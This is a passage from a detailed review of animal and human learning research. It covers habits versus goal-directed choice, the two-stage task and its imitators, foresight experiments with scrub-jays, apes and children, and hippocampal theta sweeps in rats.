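The overtrained mice had apparently not lost their knowledge of the outcome. When Manusky and colleagues inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region important for habits, overtrained mice became sensitive to devaluation again. Smith and Graybiel review similar results from rats, in which temporarily inhibiting part of the prefrontal cortex made habitual behaviour depend on its outcome. Inhibiting a region seems unlikely to supply knowledge that an animal has lost, so the animals probably still predicted the outcome, but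 the prediction had stopped controlling their pressing.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, offer an explanation for this effect of practice. In their model, an animal searches only if the expected benefit exceeds the reward it would give up by taking the time to search. That loss is the average rate of reward multiplied by the duration of the search, so an animal that earns half a unit of food per second gives up 2 units during a four-second search. The benefit depends on how likely the search is to change the choice. Early in training, the stored values are uncertain, so a search might well reveal that another action is better. After many runs, the values are precise and a search would rarely change the choice, so the animal acts on them without searching.

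Practised animals fail to adjust to devaluation because it makes the stored value wrong without making it less precise. The model also explains why animals with two equally good options stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, because neither option becomes clearly better and searching stays worthwhile. It also fits an old observation that rats at a fork often pause and turn their heads from one arm to the other, and do so less with practice. Pausing alone doesn't show that a rat is imagining the arms, though recordings from the hippocampus provide relevant evidence.

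Brain imaging in people has linked sensitivity to devaluation with prediction of the outcome. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025) taught 59 participants to play eight virtual slot machines, each of which returned a chip with a face or a house on it if they pulled the correct lever. In some blocks, the casino declared one type of chip counterfeit, and participants did best to pull the wrong lever on machines that returned it. Before the picture appeared, activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex carried information about which one was coming. Participants whose activity in part of this area carried more of that information adjusted better to the counterfeits.

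The researchers call the finding preliminary. Even if it holds up, an animal or person with a predictive map should show the same activity, because they also represent the outcome before it arrives.

### Changing what the action leads to

An experimenter can weaken the connection between an action and its reward without changing the reward's value. In contingency degradation, the animal also receives rewards without responding, so pressing a lever makes less difference to how much it gets. Smith and Graybiel describe insensitivity to such changes as a further criterion for calling behaviour a habit.

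Manusky and colleagues used a harsher version, in which the drink arrived every 20 seconds if the mouse left the lever alone, and each press restarted the wait. A mouse that did nothing for the whole hour would have collected about 180 drinks. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks, and they still pressed more in a short test without rewards the next day.

This result shows how rigid the overtrained mice were, but success on the task is weak evidence for search. The mice experienced the new rule at the lever itself, so a mouse with cached values could gradually learn that pressing had become a bad option. In the maze, the animal learns about the swapped rooms without returning to the fork. The psychologist Edward Tolman's detour experiments are closer to the maze test. An animal that knows the shortest route to food finds a new barrier on that route, and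 the experimenter then checks whether the animal takes the best remaining route from the start. In the simulations by Russek and colleagues, the simple map cannot solve this problem. It can solve Tolman's latent-learning problem, in which an animal explores a maze without food and only later learns where the food is, because the map of the maze is still correct.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people versions of both maze tests. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played twenty games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward, and rated which opening image led to the larger reward. They then saw the sequences again, but only from the middle image onwards. In some games, the rewards at the end had changed places (reward revaluation). In others, the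 middle images now led to each other's final images (transition revaluation). Finally, participants had up to 20 seconds to rate the opening images again. They had not seen those images since the change.

Reward revaluation and transition revaluation both make the other opening image better, and by the same amount. People who used only cached values would not change their ratings in either case, and people who searched would change them equally in both. Mixing the two strategies would shrink both rating changes by the same proportion, so they would still be equal. People who used only a predictive map would change their ratings fully after reward revaluation but not at all after transition revaluation.

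Participants changed their ratings in both conditions, but significantly more when the rewards had changed than when the transitions had. Their ratings stayed about the same in control games where nothing changed, so the shifts were not due to forgetting. Participants also learned the new rewards no faster than the new transitions, so learning speed does not explain the difference. In a second experiment, people moved through the rooms of a castle and made choices themselves, and they again adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

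The second experiment also included a condition like the maze with the second door in room B, where new rewards change which way it is best to go later. The map should fail there even though participants only have to learn about rewards, so this condition helps to separate a weakness of the map from a general difficulty with learning transitions.

Neither a predictive map alone nor search alone fits these results. Momennejad and colleagues combined the two in a model that fits better, though they acknowledge that replay of past experience could take the place of search. Response times slightly favour search over replay. Participants took longest to answer after transition revaluation, when a correct answer would need the most computation. If they had already done that computation by rehearsing between phases, they could have answered as quickly as in the other conditions. But people also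 slow down when they are unsure, so the delay does not rule out replay.

The experiment changed how researchers can interpret earlier work. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally treated success on either kind of revaluation as a sign of model-based learning. But much of the older evidence, including all the devaluation studies, came from changes in reward alone, and a predictive map explains those results as well as search does. Findings about the brain give some independent reason to consider a map. Russek and colleagues point out that dopamine reaches both the part of the striatum that supports habits and the part that supports sensitivity to devaluation. Conventional search does not use the kind of prediction error that dopamine seems to carry, but a learner can use closely related errors to build both a map and cached values.

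People seem able to use a predictive map without being able to describe it. Wittkuhn et al. (2024) showed participants sequences of images that followed hidden probabilistic rules. Their behaviour fitted a model in which they gradually updated a predictive map, although half of them gave no sign of conscious knowledge of the sequence.

### The two-stage task and its imitators

Devaluation usually produces one result per animal, because it ends with a single test. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task, now very popular in research on people, that provides evidence on every trial. A participant chooses between actions A and B. A leads to situation a 70% of the time and to situation b otherwise, while B does the reverse. In either situation, the participant then chooses between two further options, each rewarded with a probability that drifts between 0.25 and 0.75.

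The informative trials are those on which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose the participant chooses A, reaches b by a rare transition and wins. Cached values favour A, because choosing A was just rewarded. Someone who considers where the actions lead should favour B, because B is more likely to lead to b. If both situations had seemed worth 0.5 and the win raises b to 0.6, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.57. The supposed signature of planning is therefore to repeat a choice after a reward that followed a common transition, but to switch after a reward that followed a rare one.

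Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that this signature can appear without planning. They mostly studied a simplified task of the sort researchers might give to animals. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each situation had only one option. The chance of a reward was 0.8 in one situation and 0.2 in the other, and the two probabilities swapped from time to time.

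On this task, even a simulated learner with ordinary cached values produced the signature. Such a learner tends to prefer its chosen action more strongly on trials when that action is the better one. Choosing the better action also makes a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one more likely. The learner therefore repeats its choice more often after these events, but only because it already preferred that choice more strongly. Akam and colleagues confirmed that including whether each choice was the better one in the analysis can remove this false signal. On Daw's original task the effect was tiny, and they don't think it casts doubt on the existing human studies.

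Their other imitators are harder to rule out. One treats the place and outcome of the last trial as a cue and learns four rules: after a reward in a, choose A; after a reward in b, choose B; after no reward in a, choose B; and after no reward in b, choose A. These rules produce the planning signature, but the learner never considers where A or B will lead. It only has cached values for A and B in each of the four circumstances. Its choices depend only on the previous trial, so testing whether earlier trials also affect choices can expose it.

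A more sophisticated imitator uses all its recent rewards to infer which of the two situations is currently the good one, then chooses an action by a fixed rule. Its behaviour looked very similar to planning even in the longer analysis, and it earned about as much. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting detailed models to the choices, as long as they included both models in the comparison.

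Participants in the original task also have little incentive to plan. The simulated planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the simple cached-value learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found in simulations that planning did not improve performance. In the simplified task, the planner was rewarded more often than the cached-value learner (64.9% of trials against 59.4%), but the imitators' behavior also looks most like planning in this version.

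Akam and colleagues nonetheless find strong evidence that people use the structure of the task if the experimenter explains it first. The danger is greater with animals, because their long training gives them plenty of time to discover the rules. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a good remedy. If the common and rare transitions sometimes change places, a reward in state a no longer reliably means that A is the right choice, and a fixed rule stops working. But Momennejad and colleagues point out that a participant with a predictive map would still produce the signature on the original task. That task was meant to separate cached values from search, and it cannot show whether people search or use a predictive map.

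### What a failed test shows

If an animal keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, the food's new value did not control its pressing. The animal may still have predicted the food, as the overtrained mice show, and it may not have been acting on a cached value. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, argue that cached values depend entirely on reward, while a habit in the classical sense is a link between a stimulus and a response that is independent of reward. Repetition alone might create such a link. In their experiments, choices that people had made more often during training became more habitual, and the researchers suggest that this can happen without any external reward.

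It has been surprisingly difficult to produce this failure to adjust in people. De Wit and colleagues could find only one successful demonstration, a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in which 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks. After eating their fill of one snack, participants who had trained for three days adjusted less than those who had trained for one. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training produces habits, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed each time.

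In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist on that side. Half practised with each warning signal twice and the rest 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come on that side. If the extra practice had formed a habit, the students who had it should have pressed the useless pedal more often, but they did not. Thirty-three trials is little practice compared with a daily routine, and an announcement about disconnected electrodes is hard to ignore. Nebe and colleagues raise both problems about such studies in general. They also note evidence that habitual responses appear mainly when people have to answer within about 600 milliseconds, before they can correct themselves.

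Nebe and colleagues then used six tasks to measure habits in the same people, including devaluation, contingency degradation and a version of the two-stage task. If all six measured a single tendency to act from habit, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. The researchers found no evidence that they did. A person who fails to adjust to a devalued snack may therefore do well on the two-stage task, and a low score on either is poor evidence about how that person chooses in general.

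This affects how clinicians should understand people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often keep responding for devalued outcomes. Many researchers have attributed this to unusually strong habits. But if longer practice does not increase such responses in healthy people, the tests may not be measuring habit strength. De Wit and colleagues think it more likely that these patients have difficulty using their knowledge of the outcome to control their actions.

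## Future needs and alternative possibilities: tests with animals and children

When a rat stops pressing a lever for food that once made it ill, it is acting on a current dislike. Western scrub-jays, members of the crow family that hide ("cache") food to eat later, behave similarly. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that the birds search less for hidden food that has lost its value, and cache less of a food if they keep finding it spoiled or stolen.

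Psychologists who study foresight look for more than this. Some test whether an animal or a child will prepare for a need it doesn't have yet, such as tomorrow's hunger. Others test whether it will prepare for two possible futures when only one can happen. These abilities may well be separate, since someone could pack a lunch for tomorrow without considering that tomorrow might go differently.

### Preparing for a need one does not have yet

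Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as the claim that non-human animals cannot anticipate a future event and act appropriately if the event involves a need they don't currently have. A person who has just eaten a large dinner can still go out and buy food for breakfast. According to the hypothesis, a hungry chimpanzee might make a tool to reach food, but a full one would not make a tool for the next morning.

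A single animal that prepared for tomorrow's hunger while full would refute the hypothesis, but only if it prepared because it anticipated being hungry. A squirrel that buries nuts in its first autumn would not refute it, because, like the bird on its first migration, it would presumably do the same even if no winter followed.

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams that she is at a party where everyone is eating chocolate pudding, but she has no spoon and can only watch. The next night, she takes a spoon to bed. Pendleton and Clayton (2026) explain in *Time in mind* that passing this "spoon test" requires recalling a particular past episode, imagining a future one and acting now to prepare for it. The need must also arise in a different place or context. There is no pudding in the girl's bedroom to prompt her to fetch a spoon.

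Children seem to pass such tests from about the age of four. In an experiment published in 2011, Thomas Suddendorf and colleagues showed children a locked box and then took them to another room. Fifteen minutes later, the children could choose one of several objects to take back. Four-year-olds tended to choose the key that would open the box. Three-year-olds did so only if they could choose straight away. The box was new to the children, so a history of rewards for picking up that key can't explain their choice. Experiments with animals rarely have this advantage, because animals usually need training before they can do the task.

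### The breakfast experiment

Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) tested scrub-jays without such training. On six consecutive mornings, they shut each jay into one of two rooms for two hours. They always provided breakfast in one room and never in the other. The food was powdered, so the birds could eat it but not cache it. For the rest of the day, the birds had as much food as they wanted. On the sixth evening, the jays received whole pine nuts and could cache in both rooms for the only time in the experiment.

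Pendleton and Clayton report that the eight jays cached an average of 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. A difference this consistent would arise by chance about one time in fifty if jays had no preference between the rooms (t₇ = 3.01, p = 0.02). In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both rooms, but always peanuts in one and kibble in the other. They preferred to cache each food in the room where they had not been given it.

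In Science News' *Bird Plans*, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth called the results the first from any animal to "unambiguously" meet the criteria for planning. The birds had never cached anything in these rooms, so they could not have learned from experience that caching there was useful.

Other experiments with jays are open to that explanation. In one, Correia and colleagues (2007) fed jays one food until they temporarily lost interest in it, and the birds still cached the food they would want later. But the jays had several chances to cache, with recoveries in between. When they found a food they wanted, they may have remembered hiding it, and this may have strengthened the habit of hiding that food. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, call this the mnemonic association hypothesis, which requires a good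 memory but no thought about the future. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Michael Corballis also disputed the result itself, objecting that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

Shettleworth later suggested a simpler explanation of the breakfast experiment. Jays may just tend to cache a food in places that they don't associate with that food. This would spread their supplies, so that a thief who raided one place could not take everything of one kind. Such a jay needs a record of where it has found food, but it doesn't need to expect anything about the next morning.

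### Separating planning from spreading food around

In Raby's experiment, a jay that plans and a jay that spreads its food around should both cache in the room without breakfast. Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which the two kinds of jay should behave in opposite ways. They gave Eurasian jays access to three rooms in rotation, one each morning, and provided food every other morning. After nine mornings, the birds could cache in all three rooms. A bird that received food on the first morning had the following schedule.

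| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mornings 1–3 | food | none | food |
| Mornings 4–6 | none | food | none |
| Mornings 7–9 | food | none | food |
| Mornings 10–12, if the pattern continues | none | food | none |
| A planner should cache here | yes | no | yes |
| A bird that spreads its food should cache here | no | yes | no |

A bird that plans only for the next morning should cache only in Room 1, whereas one that spreads its food should choose Room 2, which has had food only once.

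Three of the six birds that completed the test divided their food almost equally among the three rooms; one cached nine, eight and eight items. If all the explanations that Amodio and colleagues compared were equally likely beforehand, the probability after the test would be 0.72 for an even spread across the rooms, 0.16 for food-spreading and about 0.002 for planning. In another version of the experiment, which used two foods instead of food and no food, individual tastes explained the results best.

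This is weak evidence against planning in jays. Each bird had one test, and Amodio and colleagues say that they could have missed anything but a very large effect. The birds also had to keep track of a pattern that changed every day, and their visits lasted only 15 minutes, whereas Raby's jays spent two hours each morning in rooms that never changed. A success would also have been hard to interpret, because a bird that liked to cache where it had most often found food would have chosen Rooms 1 and 3, as a planner would.

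### Simulated jays that never look ahead

In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) asked whether a simple learner could reproduce all the caching results. Their simulated birds get hungry for particular foods and remember what they cached, where, and how long ago. Each bird also stores a number for how readily it will cache each food in each place. It raises this number after finding its cache intact and lowers it after finding the food spoiled or gone. The number is close to what is called a cached value in reinforcement learning, and the bird never simulates what will happen.

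A further rule covers experiments like Raby's, in which the birds have no caches to recover during training. While a simulated bird is hungry near a possible caching site, the stored number for that site slowly rises. A bird stays hungry in the room without breakfast but soon eats in the other room, so by the sixth evening it is more inclined to cache nuts in the room without breakfast. Its past hunger produces the same preference that anticipating hunger would, without the bird anticipating anything.

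The model matched the results of 28 experiments at least as well as a rival model in which birds replay past events to predict how a new cache will turn out. The model shows that birds could behave as the jays did in the breakfast experiment without representing the future. This doesn't show that real jays lack foresight, especially since Brea and colleagues chose their rules with the experiments in view. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals cannot anticipate needs they will have later. The jays provided for such a need, but the experiment can't show that they anticipated it.

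Replications have had mixed results. Davies and Clayton's *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports positive results for scrub-jays but not Canada jays, and for squirrel monkeys but not rats or rhesus macaques. The Canada jay study repeated the breakfast experiment with only six birds, which Brea and colleagues think may have been too few. When they simulated experiments with the original numbers of birds, their model reproduced the most relevant statistical results only about half the time, compared with 85–90% of the time with ten times as many birds. A failure with six birds is therefore poor evidence that Canada jays differ from scrub-jays, and we should not put much weight on a single success with eight birds either.

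### Saving tools for later

Great apes will keep a tool they cannot use yet. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. They then let the apes choose from several objects while the apparatus was out of reach, and sent the apes to another room. Some apes took a suitable tool with them and brought it back, even after 14 hours. In a later study by Mathias Osvath and Helena Osvath, chimpanzees and orangutans turned down a favourite food they could eat immediately and chose a tool that would get them a larger reward later.

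Critics reply that the apes had obtained food with the tools before. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (Musgrave, Koni and colleagues, 2023) summarises this objection and a result that supports it. Apes that would need at least eight tools for a future task made fewer than two on average. If they had imagined the task in any detail, they should have made more.

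An experiment by Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck complicates this objection. They trained chimpanzees to swap an object for food, rewarding them many times. The chimpanzees then had to collect the object an hour before they could exchange it, and they failed to do so. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, argue that if a history of rewards were enough to make apes collect things, these chimpanzees should have collected the object. This is a good argument against the simplest associative explanation. But Suddendorf and Corballis took the same failure as a sign that apes have very little foresight.

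Osvath and Persson then tried the exchange task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans. None of them initially favoured a strip of bent metal over a piece of rope, a cloth or a wooden rod. After 5 to 14 training trials, they reliably handed over the metal for a piece of banana. The apes then succeeded when they had to choose the metal in advance, whether they could take only one object or as many as they liked, although one chimpanzee refused to take part in the single-choice version.

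These apes can evidently do what Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees did not. Their success also makes the associative explanation plausible again, because an ape that had learned to value the metal would pick it and keep it. One group's failure counts against that explanation and another's success suggests foresight, but no single group provided both kinds of evidence.

The argument over ravens has been similar. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens chose a tool or a token for later use, and did so correctly even after a 17-hour delay. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf objected that training had already taught the birds to value these objects. In 2018, Johan Lind simulated the experiments with a model that learned only by association, and it behaved much like the ravens. Brea and colleagues also think such learning is enough to explain the results of tool-use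 experiments with apes and birds of the crow family.

Monkeys do worse than apes. Capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed the delayed exchange, according to Osvath and Persson, and long-tailed macaques carried a tool for later use only after extensive training. This would be puzzling if success required only valuing the object, since monkeys also learn the value of objects. But monkeys may just be slower to learn to carry things.

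Studies of wild chimpanzees show how they prepare without a human trainer. Musgrave and colleagues examined about a year of video recordings of chimpanzees gathering termites in the Republic of Congo. Adults had brought 120 of the 143 fishing probes whose origin the researchers could identify. They brought only 4 of 21 puncturing sticks, which are durable and often lie at the nest from earlier visits, and none of 16 perforating twigs, which they can make from many kinds of plant on arrival. They seem to bring the tools they would otherwise lack. But a chimpanzee on its way to a termite nest probably wants termites already, so it is preparing to meet a current need in another place.

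### Catching something that may come out of either exit

In 2016, Redshaw and Suddendorf published a simple test of whether children and apes prepare for alternative possibilities. They dropped a prize into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. It could come out of either exit at the bottom, and participants couldn't tell which. Someone who holds a hand under one exit will catch the prize about half the time, while someone who covers both will always catch it.

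Most four-year-olds covered both exits from the start and kept doing so. Two-year-olds and great apes typically covered only one, and children improved steadily between two and four. A year later, Suddendorf and colleagues tried a version in which an experimenter visibly controlled where the prize went, in case apes were better at dealing with uncertainty about what someone would do. Chimpanzees and the younger children still tended to cover only one exit.

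This doesn't show that apes can't consider two possibilities. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, point out that an animal's failure is evidence that it lacks an ability only if we can be confident it would have used that ability if it had it. Gibbons, for example, once seemed bad at using sticks to pull in food, but their hands are poorly shaped for picking things up off the ground, and they did as well as other apes when the objects were at shoulder height. An ape may likewise find it unnatural to hold out both hands, or be content to catch half the grapes.

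Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed another explanation in 2020, that young children and animals may simulate just one way an event could turn out and then treat the result as a fact. A two-year-old who imagines the ball coming out on the left expects it there. She would see no point in covering the right exit as well, because she isn't aware of having guessed.

The proposal makes a numerical prediction for another task. An experimenter hides one sticker in a single cup and a second sticker in one of a pair of cups, so that the child doesn't know which of the pair contains it. The child may then choose one cup. She should pick the single cup, which certainly contains a sticker. A child who chose at random would pick it a third of the time. But a child who simulates the second sticker in, say, the left cup of the pair, and treats this as fact, thinks there are two equally good cups. If she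 chooses between them at random, then

$$P(\text{single cup}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{sticker}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

Three-year-olds choose the single cup somewhat more than half the time, which is close to this prediction and more often than they would by choosing at random. But a mixture of children who understand the problem and children who don't could produce a similar average.

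In *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities* (2021) and *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), Jan Engelmann and colleagues have since argued that apes do better than the forked-tube results suggest. In the 2023 study, a chimpanzee had two pieces of food and could protect them from a human who was about to steal one. The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to protect both pieces when they couldn't tell which one the human would go for than when they could.

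The comparison between conditions makes this stronger evidence than success with the tube alone would have been. A chimpanzee that always guarded everything would have protected both pieces equally often in both conditions, and one that simulated a single theft and acted on it would have protected only one piece in each condition. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of Leahy and Carey's proposal, at least for chimpanzees defending food.

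The chimpanzees may have guarded both pieces without thinking "either this piece or that one". They might have imagined the human taking the left piece, then imagined him taking the right piece, and expected both thefts. Four-year-olds would likewise cover both exits of the tube if they expected a ball from each. An experimenter could test this by having the human commit himself to the left piece. An animal that took the thefts to be alternatives should then stop guarding the right piece, while one that expected both should keep guarding it. Without such a test, guarding both pieces shows that two outcomes affected the chimpanzee's behaviour, but not that it represented them as exclusive. Choosing the single cup every time would be better evidence, since a child who expected a sticker in every cup would have no reason to prefer it. But a child could also do this by expecting stickers more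 strongly in some cups than in others, without thinking of two ways the world might be.

An animal that fails all these tests could still plan by simulating one outcome for each option and comparing them. For example, a rat could compare good food on the left with poor food on the right. The forked tube requires an ape to consider two possible outcomes of the same event, because the ball could come out of either side whatever the ape does. An ape that cannot do this may still plan well when its actions have predictable results, though it will plan badly when they don't.

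### Keeping a model of the present up to date

In *Thinking in and about time* (2019), the philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack question whether animals represent the future at all. They distinguish two systems. A temporal updating system keeps a model of how the world is and changes it when new information arrives. It keeps no record of how the world was and cannot represent how it will be. A temporal reasoning system represents events as happening at particular times, so it can represent that a room is empty now but will have food tomorrow. Hoerl and McCormack think animals and very young children have only the updating system.

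A model of the present can include much that is out of sight, so it may be enough to explain what apes and jays do. For example, when an ape carries a tool to its sleeping quarters, its model of the world may include an apparatus with food in it behind a closed door, and the fact that the tool gets food out of such an apparatus. Both are facts about the present. If the ape wants the food and likes to hold on to what would get it, it has a reason to keep the tool, and it can still have the tool when the door opens in the morning without ever having represented the morning.

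Scrub-jays could manage in a similar way. After six mornings, a jay's model may simply represent one room as a poor place for food, much as it might represent a tree as bare. If jays tend to store food where there is little, the bird will cache its pine nuts there. This restates Shettleworth's explanation of the breakfast experiment in terms of a model of the present.

An updating system has more difficulty when a place will be good at one time and bad at another, because no fixed label for the place is correct. Amodio and colleagues used a rotating schedule that comes close to this, with each room alternating between having food and having none. If a bird mastered such a schedule, and an experimenter had shown that it was not following a rule such as "cache where food was last time", the bird would have to represent something about when food was due. In the version with two foods, one jay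 cached as a planner should, but it hid only seven items in a single test, so this may have been chance. The test in which children had to choose the right key avoided the problem of past rewards, but those who succeeded could still have relied on knowing that the box in the other room was locked.

A defender of animal foresight can fairly object that this standard is very demanding. People also prepare for much of the future using facts about the present, as when someone buys milk because the fridge is empty. Hoerl and McCormack's account has to explain a growing number of results one by one, and each explanation adds an assumption about what animals like to keep or stock. I would not be surprised if some of those assumptions were false, but experimenters haven't yet tested most of them.

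### Why foresight tests don't measure awareness

Even if a jay represents that a room will have no food tomorrow, it might not imagine itself there. Zentall makes a similar point about memory. If a rat that has learned to press a lever could talk, it might say that pressing produces a pellet, yet not remember ever having pressed. A jay could likewise store the information that the room has no food in the mornings without pre-experiencing a hungry morning, and it would cache food in the same place as a jay that did pre-experience one. Tulving wanted the spoon test to detect episodic foresight, but an experimenter can record only whether the child takes a spoon to bed.

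Davies and Clayton write that there are no widely accepted signs of consciousness that do not depend on language. Researchers therefore call jays' memory "episodic-like", a term that describes behaviour without implying that the birds relive anything or that they don't. Four-year-olds can talk, but an experimenter who only counts how many hands they hold under a tube learns no more about their awareness than about an ape's. To find out whether a child was aware of both possibilities, the experimenter would have to ask her and rely on her report instead of on her catching the ball.

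Failing these tests is also poor evidence that awareness is absent. Davies and Clayton describe Clive Wearing, a musician who lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. He forgets events within seconds and cannot imagine his future, so he would presumably fail any spoon test with a delay. But he can still hold a conversation, play the organ and conduct a choir, and nobody doubts that he is conscious while doing these things.

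## Brain activity that runs ahead of the animal

When a rat pauses at a fork and looks back and forth, psychologists call the behavior vicarious trial and error. The name reflects a theory that the rat is trying out each arm in its head. A rat that was merely unsure might look around in the same way, but brain recordings can show which places the rat represents while it hesitates.

### Reading a position from spikes

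The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings, the cell's place field. While the rat runs, the timing of this firing also depends on the theta rhythm, an oscillation of about eight cycles per second. A place cell fires late in the theta cycle when its field is still ahead of the rat, and progressively earlier as the rat runs through the field. Burgess (2025), in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, explains that within one cycle of about 125 milliseconds, cells with fields just behind the rat therefore fire before cells with fields ahead of it. As a result, the position represented by the cells moves forward from the rat during each cycle and starts again near the rat in the next. Each of these forward movements is called a theta sweep.

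To find sweeps, researchers have to turn spikes into positions. They measure how often each cell *i* fires when the rat is at each place *x*, which gives a rate *f*ᵢ(*x*). They then count the spikes *s*ᵢ from each cell in a short window of length Δ*t* and calculate which place makes those counts most likely. If all places are equally likely beforehand, and the cells fire independently and randomly around their usual rates, then

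$$P(x \mid \text{spikes}) \propto \left(\prod_i f_i(x)^{s_i}\right)\exp\left(-\Delta t\sum_i f_i(x)\right)$$

Suppose one cell fires 20 times per second in the left arm of the maze, another fires 20 times per second in the right arm, and each fires once per second everywhere else. If the left-arm cell fires twice in a 20-millisecond window and the other is silent, the left arm is 400 times as likely as the right arm and about 270 times as likely as the stem, even if the rat is standing in the stem.

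Spikes like these would be noise if place cells signalled only the rat's current position. Johnson, Fenton and colleagues (2009), in *Looking for cognition in the structure within the noise*, proposed searching this apparent noise for cognitive processes that nobody can observe directly. But the formula yields a most likely place even when the firing is random, so researchers compare their results with shuffled data. It also normally can't identify places the rat hasn't visited, because there are no measured firing rates for them.

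### Sweeps down both arms

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded activity in CA3, part of the hippocampus, while rats ran mazes with T-shaped choices. As the rats made a decision, the position decoded from this activity moved down one arm and then the other. It ran ahead of the rat more than behind it, which suggests that the rat was not just recalling where it had been. Similar sweeps appeared when a rat was recovering from an error. According to Bownds (2007), in *Observing rat brains as they look to the future*, cells representing the direction the rat looked fired over about half a second.

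This fits the theory behind the name "vicarious trial and error" well, but an animal that is chasing or escaping has no time to stop and look. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) therefore studied rats on the move. They recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats that had to choose between a left and a right arm with no cue as to which was correct. Some cells with fields in opposite arms alternated, one firing in one theta cycle and the other in the next. When the researchers decoded whole-population activity, they found 141 periods in which the represented arm alternated over at least four successive cycles.

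Random firing would occasionally produce such a run too. Kay and colleagues shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, and the shuffled data rarely contained as much alternation as the real data (p = 0.0034). Individually, 93 of the 141 periods were unlikely to have arisen by chance. The alternation also occurred when rats ran fast without turning their heads, so it doesn't depend on vicarious trial and error.

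The most informative activity represents the arm that the rat then rejects, because activity for the arm it is about to enter could just be preparation for the movement. *Thinking about possibilities* cites the result as evidence that even fairly simple mammalian brains can represent two alternatives, one of which doesn't happen. Yet the arm represented did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn. Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures* reports that some cycles even represented the rat turning back, although the rat had no obvious reason to consider that.

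### Alternation where there is nothing to choose

*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rhythm in rats that had no fork in front of them. The researchers recorded 16 rats searching for scattered crumbs in an open box 1.5 metres across. Most of their electrodes were in the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, and in the neighbouring parasubiculum. They detected sweeps in 48% of theta cycles, and in 73% in the three rats with more than a thousand recorded cells. The sweeps pointed about 24 degrees to one side of the head and tended to switch sides from one cycle to the next. Three successive sweeps alternated sides 80% of the time, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled the directions.

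The sweeps also reached places where the rats had never been. Vollan and colleagues could detect this because each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern, which researchers can extend beyond the ground a rat has covered. When rats ran along narrow raised tracks, the sweeps went into the empty space on either side. In the box, they went past the high, opaque walls.

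The sweeps also continued during sleep. In recordings from nine sleeping rats, the represented direction alternated in 70% of groups of three during REM sleep, against 50% by chance. In slow-wave sleep, sweep-like runs still occurred, but the regular alternation disappeared. A sleeping rat has no turn to make, and a rat on a raised track cannot walk into the open space around it, so at least these sweeps were not comparisons of available routes.

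Vollan and colleagues suggest that alternating sweeps cover nearby space efficiently, and compare them to a bat's alternating sonar beams. They simulated an agent that aimed each sweep where it would overlap least with earlier ones. As the agent moved in a straight line, its sweeps settled into alternating between two directions, about 33 degrees to the left and right. The agent had no goal and no rule requiring it to alternate.

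This could explain the earlier results from mazes. Hippocampal sweeps in the open box averaged 27 centimetres in length and pointed about 21 degrees to one side. If a rat is 25 centimetres short of a fork, such a sweep ends level with the two arms, about 10 centimetres to the left or right. A decoder restricted to visited places will assign it to the left arm in one cycle and the right arm in the next. When the rat is further back along the stem, both sweeps end in empty space beside the track, and the decoder will assign both to the stem. Kay and colleagues found more skipping of alternate cycles when rats were approaching the fork than when they were leaving it. This geometry predicts roughly that difference, which also looks like a sign of deliberation.

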